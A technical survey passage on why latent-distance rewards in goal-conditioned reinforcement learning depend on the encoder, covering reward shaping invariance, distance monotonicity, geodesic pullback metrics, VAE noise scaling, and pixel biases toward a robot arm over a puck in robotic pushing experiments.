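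Davchev and colleagues calculate ε from demonstrations of the task by taking the average latent distance between states five or ten steps apart and adding a multiple of its standard deviation. If all latents double, ε doubles too and the same states count as successes, but stretching only part of the latent space still changes which states count. They report that the reward misses real successes if the steps compared are too close together and rewards failures if they are too far apart. Plugging in a jack is especially sensitive to this, because a plug very near the right position may still not be in the socket.

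The objection also fails if the encoder gives different states the same latent. If it leaves out a small puck, every state with the arm in the right position is at distance zero from the goal, wherever the puck is, and no choice of d can separate these states. Reparametrizations are invertible, so they can't merge states or separate merged ones, but encoders trained with different losses or data can differ in which states they merge. Even an encoder that keeps all the information in a single image merges states that differ only in velocity, so a puck sliding over its target gets the same latent as one that has stopped there.

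### Rewards summed over time

RIG's agent is rewarded at every step, so its route matters as well as its destination. Suppose the discount is 0.9 and the agent starts at latent distance 1 from the goal. It can wait there for ever. Or it can cross a barrier region, where the distance is D for three steps, and then stay at the goal. A dot in TwoRoom that is just across the wall from its target faces this kind of choice if latent distance follows distance on the screen. The returns are

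waiting: −(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = −10

crossing: −(1 + 0.9 + 0.9²) D = −2.71D.

At D = 3, crossing the barrier returns −8.13, so the agent crosses. At D = 4, crossing returns −10.84, so the agent stays where it is. Its choice changes at D ≈ 3.69. In both cases, only the goal has distance zero, the agent could reach it, and the agent has found its best policy. A plain autoencoder can move the barrier's latents from distance 3 to distance 4 without changing its reconstruction error.

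The discount affects how much this matters. At 0.99, waiting returns −100, and the agent crosses for any D up to about 33.

### Why preserving the order is not enough

Raising D from 3 to 4 keeps the distances in the same order, with the goal nearest, then the start, then the barrier. A deterministic choice between final states only requires comparing distances to find the smallest, so any change that preserves their order leaves the choice the same. Squaring the distance, as LeWM does, is one such change.

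When the reward is a sum of distances, the order of the individual distances doesn't determine the order of the sums. If the agent with D = 3 squares every distance, waiting still returns −10 but crossing now returns −24.39, so it now waits instead of crossing.

The same problem arises when outcomes are uncertain, because an expected reward is a weighted sum. Suppose one action always leads to a state at distance 2, and another leads with equal probability to the goal or to a state at distance 3. The second action has a lower expected distance (1.5 versus 2) but a higher expected squared distance (4.5 versus 4). An agent that minimises expected distance therefore chooses the second action, while one that minimises expected squared distance chooses the first.

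### Changes that are provably harmless

Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every return by that number, so it never changes which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of addition is also always safe. It uses a function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. When the agent adds up its discounted rewards, each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

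Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀).

Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other addition to the reward can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, describes a bicycle simulation from 1998. The agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. With a potential-based reward, riding away would have brought a penalty about as large as the reward for riding towards the goal.

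A designer can use this result to make the best policy the same for every encoder. The agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, and the latent distance is used only in a shaping potential, Φ(s) = −d(e(s), e(g)). A good encoder can still speed up learning. However, the designer needs some way to detect that the agent has reached the goal, and if that is a threshold on the latent distance, the best policy depends on the encoder again.

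Replacing one latent distance with another is almost never potential-based shaping. The latent-distance reward depends only on the state the agent enters. Suppose the agent can also wait in any state. Changing the distance then changes the reward by the same amount whether the agent enters a state or waits in it, so a potential that produced this change would have to be equal in neighbouring states. If all states are connected, the potential is the same everywhere, and the reward changes by a constant. Both distances are zero at the goal, so the constant is zero and the distances are the same.

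*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) lists which changes to a reward are harmless for each of many purposes. The strictest purpose relevant here is preserving all of an agent's preferences between gambles, which are probability distributions over whole trajectories. Only three kinds of change do this: positive scaling, shaping with a potential that is equal in all starting states, and changing the reward for transitions the agent can never make. If the agent can wait in any state, the only harmless change to a latent distance is positive scaling, except at states the agent can never reach, where any change is harmless.

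More changes are harmless if only the optimal policies in one fixed environment matter. Skalse and colleagues prove that a new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old one exactly when some function Ψ satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state s and action a, with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. Ψ is then the best return available from each state under the new reward, and only the old optimal actions achieve it. In the barrier example, this permits a change from D = 2 to D = 3, since the agent crosses in both cases.

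The same change can alter the agent's behaviour in another environment. If the barrier takes five steps to cross instead of three, crossing returns −4.10D, so the agent crosses at D = 2 (−8.19) but stays where it is at D = 3 (−12.29). Skalse and colleagues add that practical algorithms often fail to find the optimal policy, so it may be wise to preserve the ranking of all policies, not just the best ones.

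### Distance monotonicity

An encoder can lead an agent along the shortest route without reproducing the length of every route. Reichlin, Vasco and colleagues (2024), in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning from Sub-Optimal Data on Metric Spaces*, state a weaker condition, on which they base a method called MetricRL. Let d_S(s, g) be the smallest number of actions that takes the agent from s to g. The encoder is distance monotonic if, for any three states,

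d_S(s₁, s₃) < d_S(s₂, s₃) implies ‖e(s₁) − e(s₃)‖ < ‖e(s₂) − e(s₃)‖.

So for any goal state s₃, a state fewer steps away is also closer in latent space. Reichlin and colleagues prove that this is enough for an optimal policy if the environment is deterministic and the only reward is at the goal. The agent moves to the neighbouring state with the smallest latent distance to the goal. No other neighbour can be fewer steps from the goal, because its latent would then be closer too.

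MetricRL treats the latent distance as an estimate of the number of steps left and never adds it up as a reward. But if moves are deterministic, the condition would also keep an agent that does add it up from preferring a route that wastes moves. A route that wastes a move falls behind one that is identical up to that point and then takes the shortest way. It can never catch up, because one move brings the agent at most one step closer to the goal. After every later move it has more steps left, and therefore a larger latent distance, until it reaches the goal. In the barrier example, the barrier is on the way to the goal, so a distance-monotonic encoder would have to place it at a distance below 1.

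Distance monotonicity is sufficient but not necessary. In Wu and colleagues' perpendicular encoding, if the goal is 0.5 along one corridor, a state 0.5 along a perpendicular corridor is 1.0 away by path but 0.71 away in latent space. A state 0.4 along the opposite corridor is 0.9 away by both measures, so the encoding wrongly places the first state closer to the goal. The planner still reached every goal, because a wrongly ordered pair does harm only if the planner prefers the worse state to every better state within its reach.

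Reichlin and colleagues assume that the agent can undo every action, because Euclidean distance is the same in both directions. They leave random outcomes to future work. Their training loss encourages distance monotonicity but does not guarantee it. In a simulated maze, they sampled random triplets of positions during training and found that the share whose latent distances were in the right order rose with the agent's reward. A plain autoencoder's reconstruction error does not depend on how many actions separate two states, so it cannot favour a distance-monotonic encoder over a reparametrized one without this property.

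## Distances measured through the decoder

Reparametrizing an autoencoder changes its latents but not its decoded images. A distance computed from the decoded images is therefore the same whichever of these equivalent autoencoders training finds. The simplest such distance is the pixel difference between the two decoded images, but it again makes the reward flat when a puck no longer overlaps its goal position. The geodesic distance addresses this by using the length of the shortest curve between the two latents, where a curve's length is the sum of the changes between consecutive images decoded along it.

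### The local metric

Let f be the decoder. Its Jacobian J at a latent z is the matrix of first derivatives, with one row for each pixel and one column for each latent coordinate. A small step dz in latent space changes the decoded image by about J dz, so the squared distance that the image moves is

‖J dz‖² = dzᵀ (JᵀJ) dz.

The matrix JᵀJ is the pullback metric. If it has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, a small step along the first latent coordinate moves the image three times as far as an equal step along the second. The matrix usually changes from place to place, so the length of a curve γ(t), with t running from 0 to 1, is an integral:

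L(γ) = ∫ √( γ′(t)ᵀ JᵀJ γ′(t) ) dt.

A reparametrization h with Jacobian H changes a step dz to H dz and the decoder's Jacobian from J to JH⁻¹. Their product, JH⁻¹H dz, is still J dz, so every curve keeps its length.

For example, a decoder with a single latent might output a point on the unit circle, f(z) = (cos z, sin z). Here JᵀJ = sin²z + cos²z = 1, so length along the circle equals the gap between latents. If the goal is at z = 1, state P at 0.25 and state Q at 2.25, then P is 0.75 from the goal and Q is 1.25 from it.

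Now describe the same arc by a positive latent w with z = w². The three latents become 0.5 for P, 1 for the goal and 1.5 for Q, so both gaps are 0.5 and a Euclidean reward no longer distinguishes P from Q. The new pullback metric is 4w², and the arc lengths are

P to goal: ∫ 2w dw from 0.5 to 1 = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75

goal to Q: ∫ 2w dw from 1 to 1.5 = 2.25 − 1 = 1.25,

the same as before. With z = w³ the latent gaps are 0.37 for P and 0.31 for Q, which reverses the Euclidean ranking, and the arc lengths are still 0.75 and 1.25.

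### Finding the shortest curve

With one latent there is only one route between two points. With more, a program has to search for the shortest, and length is an awkward quantity to minimise because it doesn't depend on how fast one travels along the curve. Infinitely many timings of the same route tie. The usual solution is to minimise the energy

E(γ) = ½ ∫ γ′(t)ᵀ JᵀJ γ′(t) dt,

which squares the speed and so penalises uneven timing. Covering a length of 2 in two equal time steps contributes 1² + 1² = 2 at a steady pace, but 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5 at an uneven one. The curve with the least energy is therefore the shortest route at constant speed.

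Syrota and colleagues represent the path between two latents as a straight line plus a cubic spline (a smooth curve made of cubic pieces) that is zero at both ends. With n pieces, the conditions at the joints and endpoints leave n + 1 free parameters for each latent coordinate. The method decodes a series of points along the path and adjusts these parameters by gradient descent to reduce the sum of squared differences between successive images. This doesn't require computing J explicitly. Like most such searches, it can settle on a path that is only locally the shortest.

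### Why equivalent models agree

In their 2025 paper, Syrota and colleagues prove that geodesic distances are identifiable under four assumptions:

- The latent space is compact, which here means closed and bounded.
- The decoder is smooth and injective, so different latents never decode to the same image.
- Its Jacobian has full column rank, so every small step in latent space changes the image.
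- All the decoders that fit the data equally well produce the same set of images.

Under the first three, the decoded images form a smooth surface that doesn't cross itself. The fourth makes this surface the same for all the models, so they differ only in the coordinates they use for it.

The map A = f_b⁻¹∘f_a from Xi and Bloem-Reddy's theorem relates the latent spaces of two such decoders, f_a and f_b. A curve γ in the first space and its counterpart A(γ) in the second decode to the same sequence of images, so they have the same length when measured through the decoders. The shortest curve in one space therefore corresponds to the shortest in the other. This makes A an isometry under the pullback metrics, although it may distort Euclidean distances badly. Angles and areas measured through the decoders agree for the same reason.

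Syrota and colleagues also argue that Euclidean latent distance is identifiable only if the surface of images is flat, meaning one could lay it on a plane without stretching it. A rolled-up sheet of paper is flat in this sense, but a globe is not, which is why every map of the Earth distorts some distances.

Flatness isn't enough to fix Euclidean distances in latent space. The circular arc above is flat, as every curve is, but the distances between its latent points still changed. The decoder must also preserve lengths, up to a common scale. Flatness isn't always necessary either, because the proof assumes that the Euclidean distance is supposed to match the pullback metric, and a training objective can fix Euclidean distances without that match. For example, when the second variable in iVAE shifts only the means, all Euclidean distances are determined even if the decoder is curved. The result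 is best read as describing when the Euclidean distance and the distance under the pullback metric coincide.

### Variation between training runs

To test the theory, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different random seeds and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. For each pair, they computed the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the distance across models divided by its mean. They did this for two kinds of model. One had an injective decoder and two latents, and was trained on three classes of handwritten digits from MNIST. The other was an ordinary convolutional VAE with 64 latents, trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Its decoder need not be injective, but they checked that the decoder's Jacobian had full rank.

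On both data sets, the geodesic distances had a lower average coefficient of variation than the Euclidean ones. One-sided t-tests gave t = −8.64 on MNIST and t = −22.33 on CelebA, with p = 1.00 in both cases. The p-values are this high because the stated null hypothesis is that geodesic distances vary less, which is the claim the test should support. A test cannot confirm its null hypothesis, so these p-values mean only that the data do not contradict the claim.

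The t-values are more informative. Each is the difference between the two average coefficients divided by its standard error. Under a null hypothesis of equal variability, a t-value of −8.64 would give a p-value below one in a trillion. This overstates the certainty because all 100 pairs come from the same 30 models and so are not independent, but the direction of the result is clear.

Less variation in latent distances across seeds doesn't necessarily mean a more stable reward. If one seed doubled every distance, the coefficients of variation would rise, but the states would keep the same ranking. It matters more to an agent whether the nearest state stays the nearest, and a later paper measured something close to this.

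### Agreement between models with different priors

*Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026) compared distances between the same 1,500 images in pairs of separately trained VAEs. Some pairs differed only in their random seed. Others also differed in their prior, with one model using the standard Gaussian and the other a VampPrior, a more flexible distribution that training adjusts to the data. FashionMNIST is a data set of small pictures of clothing. The last two columns of the table give the share of images whose nearest neighbour was the same image in both models.

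| Models compared | Correlation, pullback | Correlation, Euclidean | Same neighbour, pullback | Same neighbour, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, both Gaussian | 0.99 | 0.90–0.94 | 84–87% | 58–63% |
| MNIST, different priors | 0.98 | 0.70–0.71 | 84–86% | 43–44% |
| FashionMNIST, both Gaussian | 0.98–0.99 | 0.91–0.93 | 81–84% | 57–60% |
| FashionMNIST, different priors | 0.97–0.98 | 0.60–0.62 | 79–81% | 31–33% |

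Changing only the seed gave about four in ten images a different Euclidean nearest neighbour, even though the distances as a whole correlated above 0.9. Pullback distances were much more consistent, but 13 to 21% of the images still changed nearest neighbour. The trained models are not exactly equivalent, so the theorem doesn't guarantee perfect agreement.

### Models without a decoder

The argument requires a map from latents to images, which a JEPA such as LeWM doesn't have. Syrota and colleagues extend the argument to encoders in the 2026 paper. Suppose an encoder gives different latents to different images on the data surface, its Jacobian has full rank there, and its output doesn't change when noise pushes images off the surface. Then the encoder has an inverse on that surface, which can replace the decoder. In principle, any two models of the same data that meet these conditions share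 a pullback distance, whatever their architecture or loss.

The extension includes no method for computing the inverse, and every trained model in the experiments has a decoder. A designer could train a decoder for LeWM after training the encoder. Syrota and colleagues did something similar with models of gene activity, adding seven decoders to each finished encoder. But a decoder trained later can't help if the encoder leaves out the puck.

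They mainly wanted to translate one model's latents into another's without using any image known to be encoded by both. They looked for a map that preserves the pullback distances and the distribution of latents. On MNIST models with different priors, this map identified the right image among 10,000 in 95.5% of cases, compared with 2.6% for a version that used Euclidean distances throughout.

The correct map is unique only if the data have no symmetry that preserves both distances and frequencies. Faces nearly have one, because a left–right flip leaves pixel distances unchanged and a mirrored face is about as likely as the original. Seven of 35 runs on CelebA failed, all by mapping faces to their mirror images. If a user translated a goal image's latent with such a map, the agent would pursue the mirror image of the goal.

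### Regions without data

A decoder outputs an image for every latent, including latents far from any it saw in training. Hauberg shows that these distant latents can make the geodesics, or shortest paths, wrong. In the example, the data lie on a circle in a two-dimensional latent space, and a regression model learns to map them to points with 1,000 coordinates. The correct geodesics are arcs of the circle.

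With one common choice of model, the decoder's output tends to a constant away from the data. JᵀJ then tends to zero, so paths there have almost no length and the shortest curves leave the circle. Hauberg calls such regions "teleports". With a model that extrapolates linearly, the shortest curves run almost straight across the empty middle. More data on the circle would not help, because most learning methods are biased toward smooth functions, which makes the decoder change little where it has no data.

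The same problem could arise in TwoRoom. Suppose the latents are laid out like a floor plan and no recording shows the dot inside the wall. For latents that correspond to the wall, the decoder might produce images in which the dot fades out on one side and fades in on the other. If these images change only a little from one latent to the next, the shortest curve goes through the wall instead of the door.

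The cure is to make distances large wherever the decoder is uncertain. In 2018, Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg proposed a metric for VAEs whose decoder outputs both a mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) for every pixel. As Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues (2022) restate it in *Pulling back information geometry*, the metric is

M(z) = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ.

If σ rises steeply away from the data, the rise adds to the length of any curve that leaves the data. Neural networks don't reliably produce such a σ. Arvanitidis and colleagues trained four VAEs on images of the digit 1 and obtained sensible shortest paths only when they forced the uncertainty to grow outside the data. They call well-calibrated uncertainty the largest practical hurdle and report that principled ways to achieve it are lacking.

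Both papers by Syrota's group instead use an ensemble of eight decoders. The decoders' outputs agree near the data and diverge elsewhere, and this disagreement adds to the length of a curve. The 2025 version decodes consecutive points on the curve with randomly drawn decoders and measures the distance between the results, so a step through a region of disagreement is long even if each decoder's output barely changes there.

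When distance is used as a reward, this makes it depend partly on what the training data covers. In TwoRoom, the distance would correctly treat the wall as impassable, but it would also treat a second door as impassable if no recording showed it, even though the agent could use it.

### The metric on observations

The main objection to this approach is that the designer still has to choose a metric, but on observations instead of latent states. The pullback metric measures how far the decoded observation moves, and its general formula is JᵀGJ, where J is the decoder's Jacobian and G is the metric on observations. JᵀJ is the case in which every pixel counts equally. A different G gives different distances, even with the same decoder.

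Syrota and colleagues raise this objection themselves in 2025 and answer it in three ways. Most data come with units of measurement, which makes it easier to pick a suitable metric. Stating the metric makes an analysis more transparent. And the method uses the observation metric only over infinitesimal steps along the surface of possible images, rather than between distant images.

The last answer is a strong one for camera images. When a puck with slightly blurred edges slides across a plain table, each small movement of a given size changes the pixels along its edges by the same amount wherever the puck is, so the length of its path in image space is proportional to the distance it slides. A reward based on this length no longer goes flat once the puck stops overlapping the goal position.

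However, small steps do not correct the balance between objects. When an object of uniform colour moves a little, the image changes at a rate roughly proportional to the object's contrast with the background times the square root of the length of the edges that sweep across it. Suppose the arm and the puck have the same contrast but the arm has 16 times as much edge. Each centimetre of arm movement then counts as much as 4 cm of puck movement. If the two don't overlap in the image, the distance to the goal, in centimetres of puck movement, is

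√( (4a)² + p² ),

where a is the arm's error and p the puck's. With the puck in place and the arm 2 cm off, the distance is 8. With the arm in place and the puck 7 cm off, it is 7, so the reward prefers the state in which the task has failed. Painting the puck so that it has half the contrast halves its weight again. This is the bias that Sakib and colleagues measured in raw pixels, and no choice of latent coordinates affects it.

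The argument from units doesn't help here either, because the unit of pixel values, brightness, doesn't determine how to weigh a centimetre of arm movement against a centimetre of puck movement. The argument works better for data such as joint angles, where each number is a quantity the designer may care about. A designer can inspect and change G more easily than a distance that emerged from training. But a useful G for images would have to give more weight to whichever pixels show the puck, which requires a way to find the puck. Comparing images by the features of another trained network would raise the original question again about that network's distances.

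### Metrics from information geometry

Information geometry, the study of distances between probability distributions, offers another way to choose G. A VAE's decoder outputs the parameters of a distribution over images, and Arvanitidis and colleagues measure how much this distribution changes between latents. For two nearby latents, the squared distance is the KL divergence between the distributions they decode to. Adding up these small distances along a path gives its length under the Fisher–Rao metric, up to a constant factor. The method works for any decoder whose KL divergence can be computed or estimated and then differentiated, including decoders that output distributions over categories or directions.

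One test used a VAE trained on motion-capture recordings of a person walking, with each limb represented by its direction. The shortest path between two poses, measured through the decoder, passed through plausible poses, while a straight line in latent space crossed a region without data and produced an implausible movement.

For camera images, if the decoder is Gaussian with the same fixed variance σ² for every pixel, the KL divergence between two decoded distributions is ‖Δμ‖²/(2σ²), where Δμ is the difference between their mean images. This is the squared pixel distance times a constant, so the arm and the puck keep their relative weights. If the decoder learns a variance for each pixel, unpredictable pixels count less. This can reduce the influence of a flickering light, but the weights depend on how noisy the pixels are, not on which object the user wants moved. Arvanitidis and colleagues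 describe their metric as a modelling decision because it follows from the chosen type of distribution.

### Computing cost

Computing the Euclidean distance between two latents takes a few hundred arithmetic operations, while computing a geodesic distance requires an optimisation that decodes a series of images at every step. LeWM's planner compares up to 9,000 predicted latents with the goal for a single plan, so using geodesic distances would require up to 9,000 of these optimisations before it could act.

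In 2026, Syrota and colleagues avoided the optimisation by measuring the decoded length of the straight line between two latents. The pullback columns in the table above use this shortcut. On FashionMNIST, the straight lines were typically 12 to 16% longer than the geodesics, but their lengths ranked pairs in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. The shortcut is not exactly invariant, because a reparametrization bends straight lines. It also still takes a lot of compute. With 32 steps and eight decoders, LeWM's 9,000 comparisons would need over two million decoded images per plan. Computing all the pairwise distances for 15,000 CelebA images took about 810 GPU-hours per model.

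Arvanitidis, Georgiev and Schölkopf (2021), in *A prior-based approximate latent Riemannian metric*, propose a substitute that takes less computation and needs no Jacobian. They learn a density over the latents and make distances small where the density is high and large where it is low, by the same factor in every direction. Shortest paths then stay near the data. But the swirl shears the curves while leaving a Gaussian density unchanged, so the substitute assigns different distances between the same images in two models that generate identical images. Another option is to search for shortest paths on a graph of recorded latents.

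### Robot motion

The geometric method has also worked in robotics, though with observations other than images. In 2021, Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues trained a VAE on the positions and orientations of a robot's hand during human demonstrations. The robot moved along geodesics in the latent space, so its hand could travel between new pairs of poses while staying close to the demonstrations. To make the robot avoid an obstacle without retraining, they changed the metric on hand positions so that paths near the obstacle became longer and the shortest path went around it. They could do this because the observations were the hand's own coordinates, so a designer could specify the obstacle's location in them.

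## Autoencoder distances and the number of pixels that change

A VAE trains its encoder and decoder together on pixel error, so the number of pixels that change between two states affects the distance between their latents. The decoder therefore influences a latent-distance reward, even though the reward uses only the encoder.

### How noise sets the scale of each latent

Suppose a VAE measures reconstruction error as the sum of squared pixel differences. If the noise in its latents is small, with variance σⱼ² in coordinate j, it adds on average

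Σⱼ σⱼ² ‖Jⱼ‖²

to the error. Here Jⱼ is column j of the decoder's Jacobian, so ‖Jⱼ‖ is how far the decoded image moves per unit of that latent. Rolínek and colleagues work through a decoder that turns two latents x and y into three outputs, 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. The squared lengths of its columns are 50 and 3, so noise in x costs about 17 times as much as equal noise in y.

The KL penalty prevents the encoder from simply removing the noise. For coordinate j it is

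½ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1),

where μⱼ is the latent's mean, and it grows without limit as σⱼ² approaches zero. With a weight of β on this penalty, the total loss is lowest when

1/σⱼ² = 1 + (2/β) ‖Jⱼ‖².

The left side is the encoder's precision for that latent. When the precision is high, the 1 hardly matters, which leaves the relation that Nakagawa, Kato and Suzuki (2020), in *Quantitative Understanding of VAE as a Non-linearly Scaled Isometric Embedding*, derive:

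‖Jⱼ‖ = √(β/2) / σⱼ.

One standard deviation of noise therefore moves the image the same distance, √(β/2), along every latent in use. Different latents also move the image in roughly perpendicular directions, so when each latent is measured in standard deviations of its own noise, the distance between two nearby states is their pixel distance times √(2/β). Latents that change many pixels span more standard deviations of noise.

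RIG's Mahalanobis distance uses these units, so for nearby states it is close to a pixel distance, although RIG's VAE used a cross-entropy error, which weights pixels somewhat differently. Nair and colleagues suspected that tiny variances spoiled this reward. By the formula above, those variances belong to the latents that change the most pixels.

Nakagawa and colleagues checked the relation on 50,000 artificial data points built from three independent sources with variances in the ratio 1 : 4 : 16. The average precisions of the three latents were in the ratio 1 : 4.4 : 17.7. One unit of the third latent moved the output about four times as far as one unit of the first, so the raw latents did not preserve distances in the data. On celebrity photographs, where they used a similarity score instead of squared error, the most precise latents controlled background brightness, the direction of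 the face and hair colour. Latents that controlled facial expression were less precise.

The KL weight β determines how large a change in the image must be to register in the latent distance. Raising β from 2 to 8 doubles how far the noise moves the image. Training switches off any latent that would reduce the reconstruction error too little to offset its KL penalty, leaving its mean near 0 and its variance near 1 for every image. Rolínek and colleagues report that with β = 1 this happened so much on two synthetic data sets, each with two true factors, that the VAE's scores became meaningless.

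### A robot arm and a puck

Suppose a robot arm covers 400 pixels of an image and a puck covers 16, and both differ from the background by one unit of brightness. Moving the arm aside by its own width changes about 800 pixels, the 400 it leaves and the 400 it newly covers. Moving the puck by its own width changes 32. The squared distances have a ratio of 25, and the rewards for the two mistakes are

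arm right, puck wrong: −√32 ≈ −5.7

puck right, arm wrong: −√800 ≈ −28.3.

An agent with this reward prefers the first state, even if the task depends only on the puck. If the arm is a square of 20 by 20 pixels, shifting it by one pixel changes 40 pixels, which is more than the number that change when the puck is entirely in the wrong place.

Hiding the puck also improves the reward. If the misplaced puck is behind the arm, the only mismatched pixels are the 16 at its goal position, so the squared distance halves. Tian, Nair and colleagues mapped the pixel error for different object positions and found a false minimum of this kind where the object was out of view (*Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances*, 2020).

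A Euclidean distance between VAE latents need not have the same 25-to-1 bias, because the prior pushes every latent in use towards variance one. For example, suppose the arm and the puck each switch between two non-overlapping positions, independently and equally often. The images then have variance 200 in the direction of the arm's change and 8 in the direction of the puck's, each a quarter of the corresponding squared pixel distance. A VAE with a linear encoder and decoder uses one latent for each direction whose variance v exceeds β/2, and the mean of that latent has variance 1 − β/(2v) across the data. The table gives the resulting squared distances to the goal.

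| β | Arm wrong, Euclidean | Puck wrong, Euclidean | Arm wrong, noise units | Puck wrong, noise units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.98 | 3.50 | 796 | 28 |
| 8 | 3.92 | 2.00 | 196 | 4 |
| 14 | 3.86 | 0.50 | 110 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 3.84 | 0 | 96 | 0 |

At β = 2, the Euclidean distance is almost the same for the two mistakes, while the distance in noise units nearly matches the pixel counts of 800 and 32. As β rises, both distances become less sensitive to the puck's position, and at β = 16 the encoder gives both puck positions the same latent.

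The latents are more likely to omit the puck when the objects have more positions. If each object visits eight separate places equally often, its variance is split over seven directions, with 50 in each for the arm and 2 in each for the puck. The latents then stop encoding the puck at β = 4. If the model has only seven latents, they all encode the arm, whatever β is. A nonlinear VAE can encode a position in fewer latents, so these thresholds are only illustrative, but it also prioritises encoding whatever reduces the pixel error most.

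### Why VAE rewards can still beat pixel error

The relation between noise and pixels holds only for small steps. Further away, a latent that tracks an object's position can keep changing after the pixel distance has levelled off. *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (Florensa, Degrave and colleagues, 2019) plots three distances along one successful run, in which a simulated ball had to get around a wall and reached its goal after four seconds. The images showed the scene from above at 64 by 64 pixels. The pixel distance stayed at one noisy level until the ball was close to the goal, and it never fell to zero because the images never matched exactly. The distance between true positions tracked the ball's progress, as did a latent distance trained to reflect the number of steps left.

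This is consistent with RIG, where learning was faster with VAE distance than with pixel error. Nair and colleagues also tried the latent distance of an ordinary autoencoder, adapted from an older method, and report that it often produced no meaningful behaviour. An ordinary autoencoder adds no noise to its latents, so its loss has no relation like the one above to fix their scale.

### Experiments with objects and distractors

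The clearest test of the arm-and-puck problem is *ROLL* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020). Its baseline, Skew-Fit, takes its reward from a VAE of the whole scene, as RIG does. ROLL still gives the policy the latent of the whole scene, but computes the reward with a second VAE that encodes only the objects. To remove the robot from the images, Wang and colleagues recorded it moving at random in an empty scene and used the recordings to train a network that finds its pixels.

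In two of the five simulated tasks, the arm had to push a puck past hurdles. When the goal image showed the arm and the puck in different places, the Skew-Fit policy matched the arm's position to the image but left the puck in the wrong place, while the ROLL policy matched the puck's position and ignored the arm's. Wang and colleagues also plotted latent distance against the object's true distance from its goal. Latent distance in the object-only VAE tracked the true distance better in all five tasks. When they put the whole-scene VAE back into ROLL on one hurdle task, the policy did not learn.

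Some of ROLL's advantage may come from its data. Wang and colleagues trained the object VAE on images in which they had placed the object at random, whereas the scene VAE started from images collected by a random policy, which may seldom move a puck far. ROLL also changes both the reward and the goals that the agent practises on. Removing the arm creates a new problem, because a puck behind the arm leaves an empty image. ROLL addresses this with a network that retains information from earlier frames. With 85% of the puck's pixels removed, its average error in locating the puck was about 1 cm, compared with 3.1 cm for the object VAE alone.

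Tian and colleagues isolated the effect of the distance more cleanly. Their method, MBOLD, plans with a network that predicts future images and scores each plan by an estimate of how many steps remain to the goal. In one comparison, they kept the planner and the prediction network but replaced the score with Euclidean distance in the 256-dimensional latent space of a VAE. All the networks learned from 10,000 episodes of random movement, and a trial succeeded if the object ended within 5 cm of its target. The VAE distance did worse than MBOLD's estimate on every object-pushing task, including the harder ones in which the arm had to push the object and then withdraw.

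Heavy noise probably doesn't explain this result. If the VAE averaged its error over the pixels, as another VAE in the same paper did, its KL weight corresponds to a β of only about 0.04 in the formulas above. At that β, even a small object changes the image far more than the noise does. The comparison doesn't show how much of the deficit came from overweighting the arm and how much from ignoring the number of steps.

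Tian and colleagues compared MBOLD with a planner that used pixel error on a real robot, with ten trials per task. MBOLD opened a drawer in eight trials and the pixel planner in five. Closing the drawer required more than matching the arm's position in the goal image, and MBOLD succeeded in seven trials and the pixel planner in none.

### Colour and other irrelevant changes

Changing an object's colour can also alter many pixels, even if the object doesn't move. In *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2019), a simulated puck had a random colour in every episode. Standard RIG never improved on its initial random policy, but a modified version performed nearly as well as an agent with access to the true positions.

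The modified VAE receives the first image of the episode as context. The KL penalty does not apply to the context, so training puts colour and background there and leaves the penalised latent to encode what changes during the episode. The context is identical for the current state and the goal, so it cancels out of the distance. Standard RIG failed partly because of its distance and partly because it practised on impossible goals, such as moving a red puck when the scene contained only a blue one.

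In only ten trials per method on a real robot with 20 different objects, the modified version left the object a median of 14.0 cm from its goal, compared with 17.1 cm for RIG. The ordinary VAE's latent distance reflected the difference only weakly. In a larger set of 40 trials per method, the modified version's advantage was about one standard deviation when measured by the distance between the object's centres in the final and goal images, but only about a quarter of a standard deviation when measured by the ordinary VAE's latent distance.

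These experiments, from 2019 and 2020, used small networks trained from scratch, but most of the encoders that Sakib and colleagues tested in 2026 had the same bias towards the arm.

### When pixel change and the task agree

Giving the arm a large weight helps when the task is to move the arm. Tian and colleagues ran ten real-robot trials in which the arm only had to reach its position in the goal image. Planning with pixel error left it 6.6 cm away on average, and MBOLD left it 14 cm away. They attribute MBOLD's imprecision to its training data. To make the distance sensitive to objects, they had paired states with goals in which the arm was in a similar position but the objects probably were not, and this weakened the arm's influence on the distance.

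ROLL's one exception was door opening, where its final performance was about the same as that of the whole-scene VAE. The explanation may be similar. A door covers far more of the image than a puck, and the arm moves with it, so matching the whole scene mostly matches the door too. Wang and colleagues did not test this. The RIG paper's simulated tests also favoured whole-scene matching, because their score included the arm's distance from its goal position as well as the objects' distances from theirs.

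Designers can also use the latent distance only for a bonus and let a separate reward for completing the task determine what counts as success. Zhao, Topcu and colleagues (2023) do this in *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations*, where the agent earns a bonus when its VAE latent is close to one from a successful demonstration. They note that images of very different states may differ by only a few pixels, and they train the VAE to predict the next latent as well as to reconstruct images.

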